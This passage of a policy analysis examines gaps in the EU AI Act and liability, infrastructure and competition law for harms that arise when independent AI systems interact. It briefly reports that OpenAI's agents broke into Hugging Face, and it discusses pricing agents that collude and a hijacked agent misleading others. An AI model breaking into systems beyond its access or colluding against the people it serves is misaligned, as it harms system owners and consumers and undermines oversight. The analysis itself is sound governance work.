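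The resilience rule in Article 15(4) would require the first controller to cope with corrupt data from the second, using backups or fail-safe plans, among other means. The paragraph also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in data shaped by its own biased outputs. Such a loop could run through somebody else's system. For example, the pricing algorithms in Darius and colleagues' scenario learn from market prices that they have helped to raise. However, pricing software is not on the high-risk list, and a lawyer would have to argue that a profitable price is a "biased" output.

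Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe, where applicable, how a system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. The provider writes this documentation before the system is sold, so it can cover a planned connection to a hospital database but not interactions with a product that a competitor launches the following year.

Article 72(2) is the most direct of these provisions. After a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must collect and analyse data on how it performs and, "where relevant", analyse its interaction with other AI systems. Recital 155 adds other devices and software to that analysis. The provider can use its own logs, data from deployers and other sources, but it gets no right to a competitor's records.

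Together, Articles 9 and 72 require the first firm to examine the data once the junction has jammed, treat the jam as a risk and redesign its controller if that would help. The firm can't then call a second jam unforeseeable. A duty that takes effect only after the first accident is weaker than a duty to test in advance, but product safety law often works this way, and people don't generally consider that a structural defect.

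### Four systems in one hospital

The duties in Articles 25 and 26 are easiest to judge when AI systems form a chain. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for CERRE, Schnurr (2026) imagines a hospital that buys four high-risk AI systems from four vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery. The second suggests anaesthetic doses, with more conservative suggestions for patients the first rates as high-risk. The third monitors patients on the ward and uses the same risk rating to set its alarm thresholds, which are looser for low-risk patients to reduce false alarms. The fourth uses the third's output to allocate beds and plan discharges. Each product has passed its own assessment and works acceptably alone.

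The vendor of the risk estimator then retrains it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it probably doesn't count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. But suppose the ward alarm uses tight thresholds for anyone whose risk is above 10%, and an elderly patient's score falls from 12% to 8%. The new score may be more accurate, but the alarm now waits longer before it calls a nurse. Nobody has checked whether its thresholds are safe with the new scores, so the alarm may perform worse even though no one has changed it.

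Several parties have duties here. The alarm's vendor designed its product around an outside risk score, so it should have foreseen that the score might change, and could have made the alarm reject inputs outside the range it was tested on. The estimator's vendor must analyse interactions where relevant, although it may not know that its scores set alarm thresholds unless somebody tells it. Only the hospital can observe all four products together. Under Article 26, it must follow the instructions for each system, monitor the system's operation, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the hospital has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use.

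Article 25 should link these parties by contract, but its coverage is uncertain. A company that supplies an AI system or component for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That works if the alarm's vendor bought the risk scores. But if the hospital's own staff connected the products, the two vendors may have no contract and no clear obligation to make one. Schnurr also finds that the Act contains few rules on how companies in the chain should tell each other about changes. The Act does not appear to directly require a company that modifies somebody else's system to notify the original provider.

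Alternatively, the hospital might become a provider. Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr gives a clear example of a changed purpose, in which a company licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. The rule's application is much less clear when staff in the same company merely use a general assistant to compare candidates' skills. The rule also fits poorly when an autonomous agent starts doing high-risk work while pursuing a broader task, because nobody has decided to change its purpose.

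The hospital hasn't clearly done any of these things. All four products were already high-risk and keep their vendors' names, and it is unclear whether connecting them modifies any of them. Schnurr concludes that it isn't obvious where the modification lies in such a chain or how the vendors and the operator should share responsibility. The Commission's whole-system rule might not help either, because it appears in the guidelines on Annex III, and medical devices normally become high-risk through product law instead.

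The case still supports the defenders on the main point. Several identifiable parties have duties that bear on the dangerous connection, and the hospital can see the whole chain and must act on what it sees. It is unclear who must test the four products together before a patient is at risk, but guidelines on Article 25 could settle that without a change in the law. The paper is largely a request for such guidance. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series it belongs to, and companies like these have an interest in clear rules and in a narrow reading of when an update requires a new assessment.

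### Action against systems that comply

The Act partly covers the critics' concern that harm can occur even when everyone has obeyed the law. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it, and must order correction, withdrawal or recall if the system breaches the Act. If the evaluation finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, Article 82 requires the authority to make the company responsible remove the risk.

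In the case of the two cities, an authority could therefore order the first firm to install the sensor even if its controller met every requirement. It could also open a second case and order the other firm to clear the road faster. It can obtain documentation from both, so it could assemble information that neither firm has in full. Article 82 is probably the strongest answer to the structural argument, because an authority can use it without finding anyone at fault.

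Two conditions limit these powers. An authority acts once it has reason to suspect a particular system, and the Act doesn't require it to search for dangerous combinations of products that look sound. Article 82 also applies only to high-risk systems. If an authority investigated the car-charging schedulers and found that they complied with the few rules that apply to them, it could do nothing more under these articles. Schnurr points out that under Article 80 an authority can correct a provider that has wrongly exempted its system from the high-risk class, but that helps only where the use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

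### The Code of Practice on collusion and interaction

Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail.

Nugteren writes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for Mila, the Quebec AI institute, that under the Code, providers should evaluate their models' tendencies towards collusion and miscoordination. Miscoordination means that agents with compatible goals fail to cooperate, as when two delivery agents keep booking the same loading bay. The Code also lists relevant capabilities, including tool use, interaction with other AI systems and access to critical infrastructure. Its safety measures include techniques for making whole "ecosystems" of agents safe.

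The Act's drafters and their advisers did consider interacting systems, at least for the most powerful models. Enforcement has also begun to address conduct outside the laboratory. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. When agents built on one advanced model cause trouble in other people's systems, an identifiable company must answer questions about it under the Act.

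Nugteren objects that a test of a model's tendencies cannot detect behaviour that exists only when models interact. This is a little too strong, since a company can test its model with copies of itself or with rivals' public models. In practice, though, a provider can test only a sample of the possible combinations. Ten models make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even before anyone varies their instructions or tools. The provider also has little control over which agents its model will interact with after release. Article 55 also does not cover interactions between less capable models.

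### Nugteren's reply

Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, wants to make the Act work for AI agents and does not argue for abandoning its design, which gives the brief's criticism more weight. Nugteren accepts that the Commission's draft closes a loophole and that the Act recognises interaction, but still finds two places where coverage stops.

The first concerns scope. The whole-system rule covers a configuration only if it serves a high-risk purpose already listed in Annex III. It therefore misses the collective risks of agents that different organisations control when no single configuration serves such a purpose. Nugteren adds that many narrow agents are subject to few obligations, although they may interact with one another or influence events upstream of a high-risk decision. Suppose one company's agent summarises news about local businesses, another company's agent uses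 the summaries to rate neighbourhoods, and a bank's credit system uses the ratings. The credit system's provider has duties over its own inputs, but the first two companies may have no duty to consider the combined effect of their products.

The other concerns visibility. Nugteren describes Article 72(2) as progress within "a single-provider frame", in which each company analyses the interactions its own system encounters and no mechanism exists for sharing the findings when harm spans several systems. No provider can test its system against every possible partner before sale. Common protocols that let agents from different companies work together make it harder to claim that such interactions are unforeseeable, but the Act does not explain what Article 9 then requires. Deployers buying a new agent also have no standard way to specify how it should coordinate with the automated systems they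 already run, or to check afterwards that it does.

Even the Commission's recent work on transparency follows this pattern. According to Nugteren, it confirmed in separate draft guidelines of May 2026 that the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI covers agents, and that an exchange of actions can count as an interaction. If a provider can't tell whether its agent will interact with a person, the agent must disclose that it is AI wherever such an interaction is likely. A customer would then know that the booking agent is AI, but not that three other companies' agents had shaped the offer.

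The point about scope is correct, because the Commission's wording requires linked components to serve a high-risk purpose together, and independent systems by definition have separate purposes. Each independent system may still be high-risk in its own right, as the two traffic controllers are, and Articles 9, 72 and 82 then apply to it. But the programs most likely to interact in large numbers, such as those that trade, set prices or save customers money, mostly fall outside the high-risk class.

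The point about visibility is only partly right. A company with a partial view can still prevent harm if it can see the danger from its side and remove it by changing its own product. In a hospital or a bank, the deployer can see the whole chain. An authority can assemble the records of several firms once it suspects something. Nugteren's diagnosis holds in the remaining cases, where the systems belong to different organisations and the danger appears only when somebody compares them. No provision requires anyone to make that comparison in advance.

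The defenders are therefore right about composite systems. For chains, the Act imposes duties but often leaves it unclear who must test the connections. Guidance could largely settle that. For independent systems, the Act offers partial protection if they are high-risk and very little if they are not. The structural argument therefore still holds for them, but more narrowly than it was first made. Nugteren does not expect the Act to cover every remaining danger. Collusion between agents may belong to competition law, and other dangers to the rules on energy, health care or finance.

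## The argument that other laws fill the gap

Nugteren suggests that competition and energy rules might deal with what the AI Act leaves out, and this can also be used to defend the Act. A household without power has the same problem whether software, a storm or a digger cut it off, and Europe already has laws on who must keep the power on and who pays for damage. On this view, the AI Act does not need a new duty, because it would duplicate existing ones.

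One version of the argument relies on liability. While legislators were still negotiating the Act, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposed liability as the main way to regulate AI. The paper predicted that liability would make companies track what data their systems had taken in and how to retrain them after a breach. The same logic should apply to interactions between AI systems, because a company that must pay for damage has a reason to look for dangers that legislators did not foresee and so did not cover in their rules.

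### Software as a product

The main EU law of this kind is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a directive from 1985. A claimant must prove damage, a defect in a product and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially.

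The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Only people, not companies, can claim. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss (money lost without injury or damage to property), discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves.

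Those exclusions cover many of the harms that critics of the AI Act describe. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes, but not for money the agent loses. Customers who overpay because pricing programs have aligned their prices have lost only money, and so has a family that wrongly loses a benefit after errors pass through four agencies.

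### Defects that involve other products

When the damage is physical, the directive handles connected products better than its critics might expect. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects that other products will have on it, if people can be expected to use them together, including by connecting them. Recital 32 gives the smart home as an example.

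Suppose a house has a wood stove. One company's AI runs the kitchen extractor fan, and another's closes the windows to save heat. The windows close while the fan is running, and the fan pulls carbon monoxide from the stove back into the room. Both systems worked as intended, but a court could still find the fan's controller defective, because engineers know this danger well and the fan's maker could have included a check that enough air was coming in.

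If the court found both controllers defective, the companies would be jointly and severally liable. A family with losses of €40,000 could collect the full amount from either company, which could then seek a share from the other under national law. If only the fan's controller was defective, its maker would still owe the full €40,000, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. This is an advantage over the AI Act for people harmed by several systems at once, because they need only one defective product and a solvent company liable for it.

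The directive would also help a patient in Schnurr's hospital, where a ward alarm reacted too late after another vendor updated its risk scores. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. The alarm's maker is liable for a defect in the scoring system only if it authorised or consented to the connection. Making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand does not count as consent. If the hospital's staff connected the products themselves, the patient would have to show that the alarm itself was defective, or claim against the scoring system's vendor.

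### Getting the evidence

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling what it holds, so a court could order a company to turn raw logs into a readable account. But the European Parliament and Council left disclosure by third parties to national law. Someone who suspects that three companies' systems combined to cause an accident may have to sue all three, with a plausible claim against each, to be sure of seeing their records.

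The directive also eases the burden of proof. The court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

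Even the lower standard can be too high when several systems are involved. If the records show that one of three products failed, but not which, each is only about 33% likely to have failed. That probably isn't enough under the directive. Some national laws have special rules for such cases. Germany's civil code, for example, can make every participant liable when nobody can establish which of them caused the damage.

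### When no product is defective

The presumptions make a defect easier to prove, but there must still be a defect. This is the directive's main limit, because when harm arises purely from the interaction between systems, every product may have been as safe as people were entitled to expect.

How serious the limit is depends on how courts interpret "defective". The standard is what the public can expect, and a court must consider all the circumstances, so it could decide that people expect software to be safe when it runs alongside other systems. The car-charging firms might lose on that basis, because the danger of starting every car at once is well documented. A firm whose product was involved in an interaction that nobody foresaw would be much less likely to lose. It could argue that its product met every reasonable expectation, and it could also use the development risk defence, which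 protects a manufacturer if the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect.

Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. This gives claimants some help when a single system learns something dangerous, but it is less useful when each system behaves predictably and only their combination produces unexpected results.

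Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that there is a general mismatch between liability law and AI built and run by many parties. The law relies on a linear chain of causes and a defect attributable to someone, and such AI often provides neither. Tran examines alternatives from other fields, such as the funds that compensate people injured by vaccines. The directive allows governments to use compensation schemes when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, but this provision covers only damage from defective products. Governments can still set up separate funds without that condition, as some have done for medicines.

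Power grids are an exception, because electricity is itself a product. In 2014, under the old directive, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered a local network operator to pay for household appliances that a surge had destroyed. The court treated the operator as the manufacturer of a defective product because it had converted the electricity to household voltage. On that reasoning, a household would not need to know which AI systems had interacted to cause a surge in order to claim compensation. The reasoning is harder to apply to a power cut, because no electricity arrives that could be defective.

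### Late adoption by national parliaments

All this depends on national law, because a directive binds governments and a claimant normally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Member states must adopt matching laws by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith surveyed their progress in late summer, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026):

| Progress by late summer 2026 | Number of member states |
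|---|---|
| Law adopted (Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania) | 3 |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
| First steps taken, no draft published | 7 |
| No known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain) | 5 |

Some governments have run out of time to meet the deadline. The Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed starting date for Sweden's law. Austria's government had still not submitted a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The new laws will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep excluding the development risk defence, and that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumptions for complex cases easier to use.

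The delay is an ordinary problem that parliaments can fix, but the transition to the new product liability rules will outlast it. The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed by one day. Infrastructure software can stay in use for decades. If a traffic-control system from 2025 and another from 2027 jointly cause an accident, the first will fall under the 1985 directive, which did not settle whether software was a product.

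### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused what an AI system did or failed to do. National law would have decided which kinds of damage counted, so the proposal could have helped people claim for discrimination and some financial losses.

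The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Two months later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told members of the European Parliament that a directive would not have produced uniform rules anyway, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The withdrawal became formal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In December the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge it in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. National law therefore still governs claims based on fault, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes.

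Incidents with AI agents revived the subject in 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said that several MEPs saw gaps in the law. He said that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when big companies run experiments that can cause harm. The Product Liability Directive covers such cases poorly. A manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and a company cannot claim under the directive for damage an agent does to its systems.

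The Parliament debated the question on 22 October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that covers testing and development as well as products on sale (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed national governments for blocking the earlier proposal for an AI liability directive and pointed to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Soares also cites Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, who objected that fines may punish a company without compensating its victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. The split is not purely between left and right, since Axel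 Voss, a German conservative, joined Benifei in 2025 in asking the Commission to bring the AI liability directive back (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*).

Benifei is right about compensation, but reviving the old proposal would do little for harms that arise purely from interaction. It would have made it easier to link a company's fault to the damage, and in those cases there may be no fault. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament, more ambitiously proposes strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. That would suit the hospital, which would have one party to sue. Two traffic controllers in neighbouring cities would presumably still have two operators, and strict liability would not cover software outside the high-risk class.

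### Laws that make one operator answerable

Infrastructure law is the stronger part of the case, because its duties attach to a service and don't depend on finding a faulty product. Under the EU's 2019 Electricity Directive, the operator of the high-voltage grid is responsible for a secure and reliable electricity system, and the operator of each local network has a similar duty for its area. These duties apply whether the threat comes from a storm, a broken cable or several AI systems responding to the same price.

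The grid's defences work in the same way. Operators across continental Europe jointly hold about 3,000 MW of reserve power that responds within 30 seconds to an imbalance between supply and demand, without anyone having to diagnose the cause first. For electricity, then, someone does have a duty that covers interactions between independent systems.

The NIS2 Directive of 2022, the EU's general cybersecurity law, applies to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. They must manage risks to the network and information systems they use, including risks from suppliers, and report significant incidents. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be personally liable for breaches of the law. The directive's energy sector includes operators of charging points and firms that pool customers' electricity demand, so some companies whose AI falls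 outside the high-risk class have duties here. However, these duties mainly concern keeping a company's own systems secure and available, and a scheduler can help to overload a substation while working correctly and without any security failure.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, also from 2022, comes closer to the problem. It covers non-cyber threats to organisations that governments identify as critical. Each organisation must assess natural and man-made risks to its service, including how far it and other sectors depend on each other. A water company, for example, would have to consider what happens to its pumps if the electricity fails. Organisations must therefore look beyond their own systems, although the directive does not mention AI. Governments had until July 2026 to identify these organisations, which then have nine months to complete their first assessment, so most assessments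 will arrive in 2027 at the earliest.

Finance has the most detailed rules. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage and test their technology, report major incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers. European supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that much of the sector depends on, and oversee them directly. Supervisors can learn from the registers that forty banks rely on one company's fraud detector, but not that three banks with different suppliers have models that react to bad news in the same way.

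### What an operator can see and control

An operator's duty is useful only if the operator can act on it. Grid operators can measure the load on their networks, but they often cannot see which software is behind it or what that software will do next. Their planning concentrates on faults. EU rules require the high-voltage operators to simulate the loss of important equipment and keep the system stable after any single loss. But 300,000 home batteries, all working normally, will use up the whole 3,000 MW reserve if each starts drawing 10 kW in the same few seconds.

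Control can partly make up for poor visibility, and Germany has used energy law to close one gap this way without changing the AI Act. Since January 2024, local network operators have been able to throttle new home chargers, heat pumps and batteries to 4.2 kW each when the network is close to overload, provided the control equipment is in place. They don't need to know who wrote the software. In the car-charging case, throttling the 11-kW chargers this way would have cut their total load from 3.6 MW to about 1.4 MW and prevented the outage.

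Operators of other networks have much less control. Suppose rival navigation apps all send drivers down the same residential street to avoid a jam. The road authority is responsible for the street and can close it to through traffic, but it cannot directly change the apps' advice. A duty to keep a network running also doesn't oblige its operator to compensate everyone harmed when it fails. Compensation depends on national law, which may cap the amount.

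Many settings have no operator. Nobody runs the labour market in which several hiring tools reject the same applicant, the chain of agencies in different countries that pass decisions to one another, or the open internet where AI agents from different companies interact. In these settings, anyone who argues that other laws fill the gap has to rely on general law, and the harm is often of a kind that the Product Liability Directive excludes.

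### Pricing algorithms and competition law

Competition law does apply without an operator, and it covers financial loss. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements and coordinated conduct between companies that restrict competition. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company is responsible for its pricing algorithm and cannot avoid liability by blaming the software.

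Under EU competition law, contact through a shared system can be enough to establish illegal coordination. In the *Eturas* case, the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking platform sent agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court could presume agencies had taken part in coordination if they knew of the message and did not distance themselves from it. Competing shops run a similar risk if they knowingly let one program coordinate their prices.

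Article 101 may not cover the scenario described by Darius and colleagues, in which each company's algorithm learns separately that a higher price is more profitable. The article requires some form of contact or common understanding, and the Court has long accepted that companies may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. Two programs that only track each other's public prices may have neither contact nor a common understanding. An authority could instead try to show that the companies together dominate the market and are abusing that position, but this is hard to prove.

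Some national laws go further. Since 2023, Germany's competition authority has been able to impose remedies after a sector inquiry if it finds a significant and lasting disruption of competition, even when nobody has broken the law. In principle, it could restrict how often companies change their prices. This power resembles Article 82 of the AI Act, but it can also be used on software that is not high-risk. It does not compensate customers who overpaid, because damages under competition law require an infringement.

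The table sets these laws against the duties to prevent, explain and repair harm that arises between independent AI systems.

| Law | Duty to prevent | Duty to explain | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | No direct duty, but companies have a financial reason to act | Defendants must disclose evidence in court | Yes, for injury and damage to private property or data, if a product was defective |
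| National fault-based liability | Reasonable care | Varies by country | Yes, if the claimant proves fault and causation |
| NIS2 | Security of the organisation's own systems | Report significant incidents | No |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Risks to an essential service, including dependence on other sectors | Report significant disruptions | No |
| DORA | Technology and suppliers of financial firms | Report major incidents | No |
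| Grid operators' duties | Stability of the whole network, whatever the cause | Limited by what the operator can see | Depends on national law |
| Competition law | No coordination or abuse of dominance | Authorities can demand records | Yes, for financial loss, if there was an infringement |

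## Whether systems that are safe alone cause harm together

A duty to look for harmful interactions is worth having only if such interactions happen. A case supports the Act's critics only if the harm came from several systems that reacted to one another or whose effects added up, and no single fault can explain it. At least some of the systems should also be AI. No well-documented case clearly meets all these conditions. Pricing software at German petrol stations comes closest, and the harm there was purely financial.

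### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, which the Code of Practice also mentions, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when rival charging firms compete for a substation's spare capacity. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep a price high.

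The remedy depends on whether the agents miscoordinate, conflict or collude. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of agents, treats miscoordination as an ordinary failure, because the agents miss their own objectives. Shared communication standards and better error handling can reduce it. Agents that conflict or collude can each achieve exactly what their designers told them to pursue, so there may be no malfunction to repair. The paper predicts that, under certain conditions, agents will drift into such behaviour if they gain from it, whatever their safety training. That is plausible for a program that maximises profit, but less obviously true of a language model, which doesn't pursue a single measurable payoff.

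Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. The examples in the table are invented.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent has information that another lacks | A charging firm can't see when its rivals' cars will start |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections alters the whole group | Many utilities switch to one forecasting model, so its errors reach all of them |
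| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards undesirable behaviour | Customers choose the negotiating agent that bluffs best |
| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Two traffic controllers keep correcting for each other, and queues surge back and forth |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, so all of them lose | Two delivery agents can't agree to take turns at a loading bay |
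| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Several narrow tools together complete a task that none could do alone |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents give attackers new openings | A hijacked booking agent sends false instructions to others |

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered in little more than half an hour. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite this "Flash Crash" as a case of automated trading systems reacting to each other, and put the fall at nearly a trillion dollars. The US regulators for futures and shares investigated it jointly, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their report at length.

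At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The market was already fragile. According to *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, from the CFTC, the futures regulator, buy orders for these contracts had fallen by 2:30 to 45% of their level earlier in the day.

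The 9% rule made the program's selling depend on other programs' trading. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its sales target for the next would be 1,800. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, the target would rise to 3,600, even though no new long-term buyer had arrived. Such a rule works when heavy trading means the market can absorb more sales, which is usually the case but wasn't that afternoon.

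By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and the price steadied. By then the selling had spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

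In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded that "there was no one culprit". Kirilenko and colleagues support this with records of every trade in the contract over four days. They found that high-frequency traders, the fastest firms in the market, did not significantly change how they traded as the price fell, but slower traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell did. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. On this evidence, the fastest programs' usual behaviour did not stop the fall.

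Other accounts blame Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. In 2015 the US authorities accused him of "spoofing", which means placing orders with no intention of completing them in order to mislead others. Hedgeweek reports that Sarao's fake orders made up between 20 and 29% of all sell orders in this market. In a settlement the next year, Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance and had to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). But Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, and the price kept falling for another five minutes. FindKnowDo's legal commentary *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* calls the claim that Sarao caused the crash unsupported.

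Traders normally link markets by buying where a price is low and selling where it is high, which keeps prices in line and brings in buyers from elsewhere. Another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers suggestive evidence that this trading broke down, so the large seller had to rely on the few buyers in one market.

The crash shows that automated systems can do great damage together, but it is a poor example of the gap in the AI Act. A tester who checked how the selling program behaved in a collapsing market would have found that it kept selling. That looks like a fault in one system, although the same rule would do no harm on a calm day with plenty of buyers. The program also followed a fixed, human-written rule, so it would probably not count as AI under the Act. Similar events occurred in the market for US government bonds in 2014 and in the pound in 2016. Exchanges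 have added safeguards since the crash.

### Fuel prices in Germany

The evidence from German petrol stations is much more useful, because researchers could compare places where one station used pricing software with places where all of them did. Public records hold the stations' prices, but nobody published a list of the stations that used the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in ways typical of automation, and found that most of these changes came around 2017, when the software became widely available.

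A simple comparison of stations with and without the software could mislead, because well-run stations might both adopt it sooner and make more money. The researchers therefore used decisions at the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it, since a headquarters decides for many stations at once and not in response to conditions at any one of them.

They then measured each station's margin, the difference between its price and its costs. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from the software, though better demand prediction alone should have helped them too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software. In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same co-authors reported that margins rose by 9% on average where stations had competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted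 the software and rose by 28% if both did.

A 28% rise would take a station's margin from 8 cents a litre to about 10.2 cents. Few drivers would notice paying roughly €1.10 more for a 50-litre tank, but the extra cost would fall on every customer every week, which is the kind of cumulative harm the critics describe.

It also passes the test that the Flash Crash fails. Someone who examined either station's software where the other station had none would have found no effect on margins, because the harm appeared only when both used it.

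The study's researchers inferred who had the software and could not observe how it arrived at higher prices. It may have learned that undercutting a rival is unprofitable, or it may have followed a fixed rule to match the rival's price. The working paper describes the use of this software as the adoption of AI, but only software that infers how to set prices would meet the Act's definition. The researchers also knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies, and it is uncertain whether competition law covers programs that only track each other's prices. Fernández Ashman and colleagues mention reports of similar effects among large online retailers in the Netherlands and Belgium.

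### The Iberian blackout

The Act's critics worry most about cascading failures in infrastructure. One such cascade cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a panel of 49 experts on the blackout in March 2026.

That morning the operators had calculated that the grid could survive the loss of any single element, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Generators began to disconnect at 12:32. More than 700 MW of solar power went offline in a single event in the Badajoz region, and almost 1,000 MW more followed in five provinces over the next two seconds. The blackout was complete at 12:33:29, less than 90 seconds after the first disconnections.

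The voltage had risen too high. Power plants switch themselves off above a set voltage to protect their equipment. A plant that goes offline no longer helps hold the voltage down, and the lines it fed carry less power, which pushes the voltage up further. Digital Substation reports that this process became self-reinforcing, with each disconnection making the next more likely, as the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network climbed above 435 kilovolts. E & M powernews' *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026) attributes the blackout to a lack of voltage management rather than an overload from too much solar power.

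The Iberian blackout resembles the car-charging example, except that many devices responded at the same moment to a shared voltage instead of a shared price. A plant that disconnected to protect its equipment from high voltage did what its owner intended. But some parts of the system had weaknesses of their own. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* counts at least 15 contributing factors, and ENTSO-E's own summary includes gaps in voltage control and differences in how operators regulate voltage. Particular organisations could have corrected some of these weaknesses beforehand, although no single one explains the blackout.

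ENTSO-E does not list AI among the causes of the blackout. The blackout therefore shows that cascades happen, but not whether AI makes them more likely. It also shows that testing a whole network does not always prevent them. The grid's operators had a duty to test it as a whole, and it passed. But they calculated what would happen if one element failed, and on the day of the blackout a large number disconnected within seconds for the same reason.

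### The outages of November 2026

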